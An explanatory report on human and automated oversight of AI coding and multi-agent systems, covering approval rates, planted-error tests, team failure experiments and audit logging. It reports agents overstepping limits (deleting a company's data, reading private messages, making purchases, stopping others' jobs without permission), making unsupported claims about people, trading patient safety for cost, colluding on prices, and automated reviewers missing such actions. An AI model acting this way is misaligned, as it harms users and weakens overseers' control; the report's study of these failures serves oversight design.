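Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and with the API that other firms use to build agents on Claude. At the time, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched to fully automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions.

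Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of oversight. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Someone who approves each action can also reject a bad one at the prompt, and so has less need to interrupt. The data don't show how many harmful actions either group stopped.

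Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat as new users arrived. On the API, people were involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for the most complex ones. Claude made these classifications and tended to overestimate human involvement, so the true figures are probably lower.

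### How often users accept requests

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Most permission requests concern routine commands, so the 97% doesn't prove that users were careless, but even careful users are unlikely to have found many problems if they rejected only 3% of requests.

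Many users avoid approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them. Nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain shell commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Because the paper examined only reports of damage, it cannot show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

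OpenAI has published comparable data on its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside the company. The agent took 9,280 within its sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user, but a second model reviewed them instead and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

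Cursor now offers a similar automated review, and Anthropic made its version the default on several plans in August. Developers who want to approve every action themselves therefore increasingly have to choose that setting.

### The permissions in Tencent's CodeBuddy

The Chinese technology company Tencent leaves more decisions to its engineers. Its coding agent, CodeBuddy, asks for approval depending on the type of action, according to an IMDA case study.

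| Action | Approval by default | How long an approval lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Read files or list folders | Not needed | Does not apply |
| Edit files | Needed | Until the session ends |
| Run shell commands | Needed | Permanently, for that project or command |
| Make network requests | Needed | Not stated |
| Use an MCP tool | Set by "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules, after a trust check on each new server | Depends on the rules |

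Users and organisations can change the defaults for each project. They might let an agent make routine edits without asking in a prototype that has no access to live systems, while a project that holds secret keys should have stricter settings.

CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain language. Tencent's example is a dense one-line command that backs up a database. CodeBuddy explains that the command will copy and compress the whole database, save the copy under today's date, ask for the password and leave the original unchanged. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again.

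The explanations tell reviewers more than a command alone would, but they will be wrong if whoever writes them misunderstands the action. Tencent's example is in the first person, which suggests that the agent writes them. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data apparently believed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, so its explanation would presumably have repeated the mistake. A safer request would include facts looked up by other software, such as the name of the environment and the number of records affected.

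The durations are also questionable, because approval for a shell command lasts longer than approval for an edit to one file, even though the command can do far more damage. OpenAI lets Codex users approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They concluded that permission systems should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. Letting agents read files without approval also carries some risk, since the agent at PocketOS found its access token by reading an unrelated file. The case study does not report how often engineers reject requests or how many mistakes they miss.

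### Experiments with planted errors

Usage data cannot show whether a person should have rejected a request. Researchers can find out by planting errors that they already know about.

Anthropic reported an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

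The testers had little at stake because the code wasn't theirs, and a developer protecting a live database would probably review actions more carefully. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product. Even so, a careful reviewer would have to do several times better than these testers for approval alone to be a dependable safeguard. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

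How often people catch an error also depends on its type. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports. Each table came with an emissions figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and the researchers had made some of the figures wrong. Participants caught 82% of figures with mistakes such as swapped digits and 77% of those taken from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of those with errors that required understanding the reporting rules to spot.

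In half of the groups, people who rejected a figure also had to enter the correct one. They rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. People may also let more errors through in other systems where rejecting takes more effort than approving. If the furniture maker asks its clerk for a written reason for each rejection, it should ask for one for each approval too. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference.

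Faulty AI advice can mislead experts too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. That group's diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment, and its rate of correct first-choice diagnoses was 18 points lower. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether the physicians would have done better working alone.

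Results were milder in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%) and corrected a mistake after good advice in 29. The 560 include assessments in which the advice was right, so the rate among those with wrong advice was higher than 7%.

Better design can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which half of the 72 physicians saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, based on assessments by three other models. Those physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. An approval request could carry a similar warning when a second model disagrees with the agent.

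### What override rates and review times can show

Singapore's framework suggests that firms track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions. This override rate combines three quantities:

override rate = (share of actions that are wrong × share of those that reviewers catch) + (share of actions that are right × share of those that reviewers reject by mistake)

Very different teams can therefore have the same rate.

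| Team | Actions that are wrong | Wrong actions caught | Correct actions rejected | Override rate | Errors let through in 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | Half | None | 0.5% | 50 |
| B | 0.5% | All | None | 0.5% | 0 |
| C | 1% | None | 0.5% | About 0.5% | 100 |

Team B needs no changes, but team C's reviewers only delay correct work. A manager who saw just the override rate could not tell the two teams apart.

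The firm can tell the teams apart by mixing 200 requests that it knows to be wrong into the normal work. Team A will catch about 100, team B all 200 and team C none. For team A, dividing the override rate of 0.5% by the catch rate of 50% then gives the agent's real error rate, 1%. This calculation works only if reviewers rarely reject correct actions, which the firm can check by re-examining a sample of rejections.

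A small test gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch ten of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be between about 27% and 73%. The planted errors should also resemble the agent's real ones. A firm that planted only swapped digits might measure a catch rate near the 82% that Beck and colleagues found, even though its reviewers would miss most errors that can only be spotted with knowledge of the rules. Approving a planted request should cause no harm. In the invoice system, the payment tool could detect planted requests and discard them.

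Auditing approved actions is another way to tell the teams apart. About 0.5% of team A's approved actions would be wrong, so a random sample of 600 would contain at least one error about 95% of the time. The auditor has to check each action more carefully than the reviewer did, or the audit will miss the same errors.

A one-second response to a complicated request is good evidence that nobody read it, but a response that took nearly a minute is not evidence that somebody understood it. In the emissions experiment, people spent an average of 55 seconds on correct figures and 54 on incorrect ones, and 55 seconds whether their own answer was right or wrong. Those who took longer over the whole task did somewhat better once Beck and colleagues accounted for other differences.

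Firms also have to decide whether they can spare the time for review. A reviewer who gets 400 requests a day and spends 20 seconds on each needs about 2.2 hours. If the firm allows only half an hour, the reviewer has 4.5 seconds per request. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in its own use. The same cut would leave this reviewer with 64 requests a day, and 2.2 hours would allow about two minutes for each. The remaining requests would probably be harder to judge, because the sandbox removes the easy ones.

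### Four forms of human oversight

Approving each action is only one way for a person to oversee an agent.

| Form | What it can prevent | Main weakness | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Any single harmful action, before it happens | Attention falls as requests accumulate | A few serious actions |
| Approving a plan | A wrong approach, before work starts | The agent may meet problems that the plan did not cover | Long tasks with clear stages |
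| Watching and interrupting | Further damage, once someone notices a problem | The person may be too slow or looking elsewhere | Slow, visible work that people can undo |
| Auditing afterwards | Repeats of the same mistake | The first harm has already happened | Frequent, reversible actions |

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they give plans more thought than single commands. Part of the difference in rejection rates must come from taste, since a developer can dislike a harmless plan. Plans also come at a point when many users are willing to be interrupted. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

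However, an approved plan does not limit what the agent does next. A sensible plan for PocketOS's routine task would not have included deleting a volume. Plan approval therefore needs software that stops the agent when it tries something outside the plan and requires human approval before it continues.

Watching the agent would not have prevented the PocketOS deletion either, because it took only nine seconds. Watching suits work slow enough for someone to react, and it becomes harder when one person runs several agents at once. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland note in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that approvals also become harder in that case, because engineers have to switch between requests from different agents.

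*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces, so a developer who reviews only the code could miss a deleted file or a changed setting. Many developers do not read all the code either. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25% of 116 survey respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it.

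### Whether fewer approvals improve oversight

The argument for fewer approvals is that reviewers have limited attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and finds that referring more actions to this person can make a system less safe. The result comes from a model rather than observations of people, but it fits the decline that Anthropic measured among its testers.

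A reviewer who gets 400 requests a day, four of them dangerous, would catch one dangerous request every five days at the testers' late-session rate of 5%. If software handled 360 of the harmless requests and the reviewer's catch rate rose to the early-session 17%, the reviewer would catch about two every three days. Fewer requests would also give people less reason to turn approvals off, a risk that Trębacz and colleagues associate with asking too often.

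But in this example more than three dangerous actions a day would still get through, so a person reviewing a shorter list is still not a reliable last defence. A shorter list also helps only if the software passes on the right requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, according to the company's March account. In most of these misses, it identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic acknowledged that switching to the automated reviewer is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

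An experiment gives further reason for doubt. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

| How the system handled permissions | Average requests | Unrequested actions blocked |
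|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 18 | 60% |
| A model approved some actions and passed on the rest | 10 | 54% |
| The person set rules in advance for four kinds of action | 10.9 | 40% |

In the second group, the model referred only ten actions to people for approval, including all seven unrequested ones, yet people still approved 46% of those seven. In the third group, people could ban a whole category of action, such as spending money, but chose "ask me" for 81% of their rules. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions the system referred to them.

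The sessions took about 11 minutes, too short for much fatigue, and nobody's real money or messages were at risk. Yan added some people to the third group without randomly assigning them. The results show that asking less often does not guarantee better answers. They do not show that fewer requests make people careless, since many participants may simply have found the extra actions helpful.

Developers of agents also have a commercial interest in how much human approval their agents need. Anthropic reports that business users of its automated mode complete about 25% more code changes, and it also chooses the default setting and publishes the safety comparison. Software is easier to check than most work because people can run and test it. A firm cannot test a payment in the same way, so the habits of experienced programmers may be a bad model for an accounts department.

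Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. The evidence supports this, and the EU's AI Act already requires effective oversight without prescribing approval of each step. But the evidence does not justify dropping approval for irreversible actions. Only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's API data appeared to be irreversible. If only those needed approval, 10,000 tool calls would produce 80 requests, which would take a reviewer about 27 minutes at 20 seconds each, or two hours and 40 minutes at two minutes each.

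The share will be much higher for an agent whose main job is to make payments. The furniture maker could let its agent pay small matched invoices without approval, audit a sample of those payments, and send the clerk only large or unusual invoices. It should then plant a few false invoices among the ones the clerk reviews to test whether the clerk notices them.

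## Experiments on groups of agents

People tire of reviewing an agent's work, so a firm might have other agents do it. At the furniture maker, one agent could read each invoice, a second could match it to an order, and three more could check the match before a payment agent sends the money. The group could still fail in ways that testing each agent alone would not reveal.

One reason is that small errors build up over many steps, which is the concern behind Singapore's system complexity factor. If each step independently succeeds 98% of the time, the chance that every step succeeds is about 90% for five steps and about 67% for twenty.

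Checkers can catch some of these errors, but their value depends on whether they miss different errors. For example, each of the three checking agents might miss 10% of false invoices.

| How the checkers' misses overlap | False invoices that all three miss |
|---|---|
| The misses are independent | 0.1% |
| Half of each checker's misses are invoices that fool all three | About 5% |
| All three have the same blind spots | 10% |

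In the middle case, a fourth checker with the same weakness would barely help. Testing each checker alone would show a 10% miss rate in every case, so to tell the cases apart, the firm has to give all three checkers the same false invoices and count how many get past all three. Out of 200 false invoices, probably none would get past three independent checkers, while about 20 would get past three with identical blind spots.

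### Types of group failure

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, written by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) for the Gradient Institute in Australia, describes six ways agents under one organisation's control can fail as a group. Its examples are hypothetical.

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | Later agents build on an early error | A forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000, and other agents order materials, rearrange the factory and book trucks |
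| Communication failure | Two agents interpret a message differently | One agent reports that a damaged substation is "stable", meaning out of danger but fragile. Another tells residents to use power normally, which causes a second blackout |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on the same model share its weaknesses | Five fraud-detection agents all miss the same new scheme |
| Conformity bias | Agents go along with one another's mistakes | One agent pushes for a social media campaign, and the rest of the panel drops better ideas |
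| Deficient theory of mind | An agent does not allow for what the others know or will do | One agent orders extra games consoles to meet a surge in demand while another raises the price by 250%, so the consoles do not sell |
| Mixed motives | Agents pursue separate targets at the organisation's expense | Agents for different departments agree on a deadline that suits none of them |

Monoculture and conformity can look alike, because in both cases all the agents agree on a wrong answer. Conformity develops when agents see each other's opinions, so a firm can reduce it by having each agent vote before it sees the other votes. That would not help with monoculture, because the agents would make the same mistake separately. Using different models may help, but Reid and colleagues warn that different models often share training data and design.

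*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal. In one of the paper's simulations, two models each followed the driving rules they had learned, so the one trained on American rules pulled over to the right for emergency vehicles and the one trained on Indian rules pulled over to the left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 cases, compared with two of 40 for models without this training.

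Conflict arises when agents with different goals reach a worse result than they could have. Hammond and colleagues cite a test of 15 language models that shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the best models used up the resource in nearly half of the runs. Those models are now old, so the rate may be different for newer ones.

Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, usually because it harms someone else. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms in 2017, their margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations. These algorithms were not language-model agents.

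Coordination failures and collusion need different remedies. Agents with the same goal can often coordinate if one announces its plan and the others follow, but between competing sellers, announcing plans could itself be a way to collude.

### Why teams caught fewer sepsis cases than single agents

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, April 2026) reported on 12 tasks in which teams of agents could do better work than a single agent but behave less ethically. In November, four of the same researchers looked for the cause in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), which compared single agents with teams running on the same model, using five Claude models. In the two programming tasks, each team had a project manager that divided the work among eight coders, which could not message one another.

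The first task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget allowed treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients. Because 28 of the 100 had sepsis, the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

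Teams running on Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6.

In the second task, the agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many readers but include little misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap here, at three points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. A firm therefore cannot assume that a better model makes a safer team, or that a team that behaves well on one task will behave well on another. Neither goal was fully achievable. Only 45 of the 90 test articles were accurate, so any list of 50 had to include at least five false ones, twice the permitted rate. Single agents and teams faced the same limits, so this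 does not invalidate the comparison.

In the sepsis task, the teams chose to save more money at the expense of patients than the single agent did, and the study uses the single agent's choice as its standard. The gap therefore does not mean that the teams wrote bad programs. A program that treated everyone would get a perfect safety score but miss the budget by a wide margin.

#### Diffusion of responsibility

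Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to others. They had another Claude model read the records of each run and note whether any agent tested the whole program, found that it endangered patients and tried to fix it. Teams running on Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents. A coder in charge of one part could do exactly what the manager had asked and never see how the finished program performed.

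Across all the models, single agents caught about 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. Adjusting statistically for testing, discovery and attempted fixes shrank the difference to about four points, which was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that a team whose agents test and fix the whole program does nearly as well as a single agent.

The calculation cannot prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap. The model that judged the records also had access to the number of patients each program had missed, which could have influenced its judgements, although it had to support them with quotations. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7.

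#### Which remedies worked

| Change to the team | Result |
|---|---|
| A group chat for all nine agents | Helped two models partly in the sepsis task, but was unreliable overall |
| A reviewer had to approve each part, in some versions with instructions to consider the safety of the whole program | Did not reliably close the gap |
| Every coder was responsible for safety | Did not close the gap in the sepsis task |
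| One coder was responsible for safety and could change any file | Helped most models in the sepsis task, but not consistently |
| The manager wrote a safety document before dividing the work | Helped modestly and inconsistently |
| A safety lead and a safety document together | Brought teams back to the single-agent range in the sepsis task, and close to it in the news task for every model except Opus 4.6 |

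Making one agent responsible worked better than making all of them responsible, as diffusion of responsibility would predict. The safety document hardly changed how often agents tested the program, so it probably worked in a different way, by making them more cautious when they wrote their own parts. The combined remedy also worked in most of the worst runs, which matters more to a hospital than a good average result.

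Srinivasan and colleagues then tested the successful remedies on teams of agents that wrote consulting proposals, some of them for unethical projects such as evading sanctions. The gap between teams and a single agent was clear with Opus 4.1, less clear with Opus 4.7, and smaller still with the other models. Adding an ethics lead outside the usual chain of command raised the Opus 4.1 teams' scores above the single agent's.

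The experiment used only Claude models, on tasks designed to make safety conflict with cost. It is therefore poor evidence of how large the gap would be in ordinary office work, but better evidence of which remedies to try first.

### Agents that act for different people

All the agents in those teams worked towards a common goal. When the furniture maker's agent arranges a delivery with a timber supplier's agent, each acts for a different company. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied a similar situation, in which each user had a separate agent and the users had to share something scarce. They compared these groups of agents with a single coordinating agent that served everyone, using up to five models and 77 scenarios in four simulated settings.

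The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5, with teams whose agents could exchange messages.

| What the users shared | Measure of success | Coordinator | Team | A remedy that helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget for research | Value of finished work, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% | A lead agent that directs the others |
| Test machines before a software release | Value of the changes released, compared with the best plan | 92% | 81% | Telling the agents the order of priority |
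| A fully booked clinic's calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | Instructions to book urgent patients the same day and act on all available information |
| A group food order, reservation or trip | One user's particular request honoured | About twice the team's rate | – | Blocking the order until the agent has read its messages |

The teams failed for different reasons. With the computing budget, many agents in large teams did nothing. Among agents running on Claude Sonnet 5, 66% took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of 16. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a firm that measured only total output might reward it.

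In the group orders, the user's request often reached the model too late. In at least 94% of completed runs, someone had sent the request to the agent placing the order, but it was in the model's input by the time of the order in only 47% to 67%. Agents also changed other users' choices, and in more than half of the Claude teams' runs they made claims about people that their information did not support. These behaviours accompanied poor results, but Paliskara and colleagues do not establish that the behaviours caused them.

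Letting agents message one another helped in some settings but not in others. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81% of cases without messaging, compared with about 70% with it, though the agents without messaging still had shared patient notes and a calendar. In the budget and group-order settings, teams did very badly without messaging.

The remedies did not transfer well between settings. Leads greatly improved the use of the computing budget, but letting only a lead place the group order made almost no difference. The software check on unread messages worked better for group orders: when the researchers reran failed Opus 5 orders, 73% honoured the request with the check, compared with 46% without it. At the clinic, written instructions alone raised Opus 5 teams to 95%, above the coordinator. This is an exception to the general preference for structural controls, because the agents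 there needed instructions more than restrictions.

The coordinator also received every user's request, an advantage that companies may be unable to copy. The furniture maker would be unlikely to give a rival's agent its stock levels and budget. None of the scenarios involved real companies, contracts or money, so the results show how separate agents can fail each other but don't measure how often trading partners' agents will do so.

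#### Agents that all make the same choice

Agents from different companies may also run on the same model and so make the same choice at the same time. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested this with groups of nine agents. Each agent saw the same record and then chose where to send a request. A group could complete up to eight jobs.

Groups of nine agents running on a model called Sol completed six jobs on average. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent also received a different number, but fell to 5.12 when they all received the same number. A Gemini model also did best with different numbers. Claude Haiku's agents kept choosing the same option in every condition. The different numbers apparently helped otherwise identical agents choose different options.

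If furniture makers' agents all receive the same report of cheap oak, they might all order from one sawmill, even though each order is reasonable by itself. Testing one company's agent would not reveal the problem. The sawmill could protect itself with a booking system that limits orders, which would work however its customers configure their agents.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

In 2024, Fish and colleagues had language-model agents set prices for competing firms. The agents could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude, yet prices rose above the competitive level. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), which summarises the experiment, reports that the wording of the prompt made a large difference, with higher prices when it emphasised long-run profit than when it pointed out that lower prices could increase sales.

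*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested how pairs of agents set prices. Two DeepSeek-R1 agents that gave weight to future profits kept prices 22% above the competitive level, and agents using a more recent commercial model kept them 57% above it. Differences between the agents weakened the effect, but a difference in model size alone did not, because the larger model could set a high price and the smaller one could follow it.

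*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), however, found that mixing models did not reliably disrupt collusion, so a furniture maker should not assume that buying a different pricing agent from the one its rival uses will prevent collusion. The paper also describes an earlier study in which an enforcement mechanism reduced collusion but a ban in the prompt did not.

These markets are much simpler than real ones, where prices also depend on delivery times, reputation and long-term contracts. But a firm can take some precautions without an exact estimate of the risk. It could base its agent's prices on its own costs and stock, and have someone investigate when its margins and its rivals' prices rise together. Ignoring rivals' prices completely would make collusion harder, but the firm could lose sales.

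### How the frameworks' advice holds up

#### A responsible agent

The experiments most strongly support putting one agent in charge of the overall result. IMDA lets firms tie an agent's identity to a supervising agent as well as to a person or department. In the sepsis experiment, the lead also needed authority over the whole program, which conflicts with least privilege. An attacker who took over an agent that could change every file would control everything the team produced.

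A firm may not need to give its lead agent that much power. In the computing-budget experiment, leads that could only advise other agents also improved results. The furniture maker could try a lead that can read all the invoice records and can pause payments but not make or change them. Neither study tested that exact arrangement. A person would still have to take responsibility for the payments, since a lead agent cannot be legally accountable.

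#### Agents that check other agents

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve actions with high stakes. They also suggest that a second agent check new tasks against policy, and that redundant agents check each other's outputs.

The experiments support this advice only weakly. In *Aligning AI Teams*, reviewers did not reliably make the teams safer, even when told to consider the whole system. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment described earlier, but it only had to judge one action at a time, whereas the sepsis program's danger appeared only when the parts worked together. A checking agent is therefore more promising for checking whether a payment matches its order than for judging the safety of a whole system.

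None of these experiments measured how often several agents approve the same wrong payment. Until someone does, a firm should not multiply the checkers' individual miss rates as if they were independent. It would be safer to replace one of the three agents with ordinary software that compares the bank account with the one on file. That software could have its own faults, but it would not share the model's.

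#### Limited memory and structured messages

Sharing as little memory as possible, as Singapore advises, protects against leaks and hidden instructions but can make coordination harder. At the clinic, Opus 5's coordinator succeeded in 85% of cases in which information about a patient arrived over several calls, while teams of separate agents succeeded in 70%. In 80% of the cases that the teams missed, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end but did not act on them.

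The firm should therefore decide which facts each agent needs and share those, rather than simply share as little as possible. The matching agent needs to know that a delivery was incomplete, but it doesn't need to see the warehouse manager's other emails. Shared information can also help, as the safety document did in the sepsis task.

Neither of the two main studies compared messages with set fields against free text. Set fields would probably prevent misunderstandings such as the one about the "stable" substation, because the message could include a separate field for whether residents may use power normally. They would not correct the misread sales figure, since a number field would accept either 105,000 or 10,500. They also would not help an agent that places an order before it reads its messages. The Five Eyes guidance also recommends checking that each message is intact and recent,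 which could stop an agent from acting on an outdated approval.

#### Evidence outside simulations

All the measured effects of these remedies come from simulations. Real cases of harm include the gym-booking incident, which involved one agent, and a case cited by Paliskara and colleagues in which a group of agents hijacked a public wiki. These cases show that the risks are real, but nobody reran the tasks with a different arrangement of agents to see whether it would have prevented the harm.

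Longer trials may reveal problems that short tests miss. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes AI Village, where 27 agents work for eight hours a day on goals such as setting up online shops. An open-ended trial like this is closer to real work, but it cannot show how well one agent would have done alone.

A deployer can make that comparison itself. Thorough tests are expensive. Running the 74 scenarios that Paliskara and colleagues plan to release takes about 3.4 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) for a single run with Opus 5 teams. But the furniture maker needs to test only its own task. It could give the same 500 past invoices, including some false ones, to a single agent and to the proposed group in a test environment that cannot make payments. If the group does worse, the firm could let one agent do all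 the matching and checking. For security, it should still keep the agent that reads strangers' PDFs separate from the one that can pay.

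## Logging: reconstructing one payment handled by three agents

When a group of agents makes a mistake in live use, the firm has to find out which agent made it and why. A hypothetical case shows what a useful log would contain.

### A payment to the wrong supplier

The furniture maker owes €4,800 to Alder Timber, but its agents send the money to Alder Transport, a haulage company it also uses. The payment tool accepts only accounts on file, and it does not block the payment because Alder Transport's account is one of them.

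The table shows the trace. Every entry also records the task identifier, T-418, and the accounts clerk as the person the agents represent. An entry's parent is the earlier entry that started it.

| Entry | Parent | Time | Agent | Model and prompt version | Request or tool call, and result | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 09:14:00 | Planning | Model A, prompt 12 | Pay invoice 2207 from Alder Timber, €4,800. Result: reported as paid | – |
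| 2 | 1 | 09:14:03 | Retrieval | Model A, prompt 8 | Find Alder Timber's supplier number. Result: 141 | – |
| 3 | 2 | 09:14:04 | Retrieval | Model A, prompt 8 | Tool call: find supplier "Alder". Result: 141 Alder Transport; 114 Alder Timber | – |
| 4 | 1 | 09:14:09 | Payment | Model B, prompt 5 | Pay supplier 141 €4,800 for invoice 2207. Result: paid | – |
| 5 | 4 | 09:14:14 | Payment | Model B, prompt 5 | Tool call: create payment of €4,800 to supplier 141. Result: accepted | "Pay Alder €4,800?" Shown to the clerk at 09:14:10, approved at 09:14:13 |

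The firm can find the cause by working backwards through the log. The payment agent paid supplier 141 because the planning agent told it to, and the planning agent got that number from the retrieval agent. In entry 3, the retrieval agent shortened the supplier's name to "Alder". The search returned two companies, and the agent sent the first one's number to the planning agent.

The clerk approved the payment in three seconds, but reading the request more slowly would not have helped, because the request did not give the supplier's full name. The firm could fix both faults by showing the full name in approval requests and having the payment tool check the supplier number against the purchase order.

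Each field in the trace answers a different question, as becomes clear when one of them is missing.

| Missing field | Question the firm can no longer answer |
|---|---|
| Task identifier | Which of the morning's many searches and payments belong to this invoice? |
| Parent identifier | Which agent's request led to the search, and which led to the payment? |
| Agent identity | Which agent shortened the name? |
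| Person represented | Whose authority did the agents use, and did it cover €4,800? |
| Model and prompt version | Did the fault begin with a recent change, and which other payments need checking? |
| Tool call | Did the agent search for the wrong name, or did the supplier register give a wrong answer? |
| Tool result | Was the right supplier among the results? |
| Approval | Did anyone approve the payment, and what information did they have? |
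| Time | Did the approval come before the payment, and how long did the clerk take? |

The firm could recover some of this elsewhere. For example, its bank statement would show the amount and the recipient. But no other record would contain the shortened name.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

The firm can use an existing format for its traces. IMDA suggests tracing agents with OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the records software keeps about its own operation. Each timed entry in a trace is a "span". The spans in one task share a trace identifier, and each span after the first also records its parent span.

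OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for an agent's identifier, name and version. It has separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded, which may differ. But it has no field for a person's approval or for the person an agent represents. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* argues that the conventions are better suited to a developer who wants to know which software ran than to an auditor who wants to know who authorised it. A firm can add its own fields, though other companies' software may not recognise them.

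The default settings are a bigger problem for the furniture maker. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, software should not record instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in, because they are often large and sensitive. Recording the arguments and results of tool calls is also optional. With the defaults, entry 3 would show that the retrieval agent had searched for a supplier, but not the name it used or the two companies it found, so the firm could not determine the cause from the trace.

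The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that they moved to a separate repository in June and still had no official release there on 21 August. The newer version adds operations for planning and for whole workflows, which would suit this case. Until the names are final, a firm should record which version of the conventions each log uses.

### Detecting changes to a log

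Suppose the developer who maintains the retrieval agent wants to hide the mistake and changes "Alder" in entry 3 to "Alder Timber". A hash chain would make the edit detectable. It uses a hash function, H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. Changing a single letter produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a good hash function there is no practical way to find a second text with the same fingerprint.

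Each entry's fingerprint also includes the previous entry's fingerprint:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

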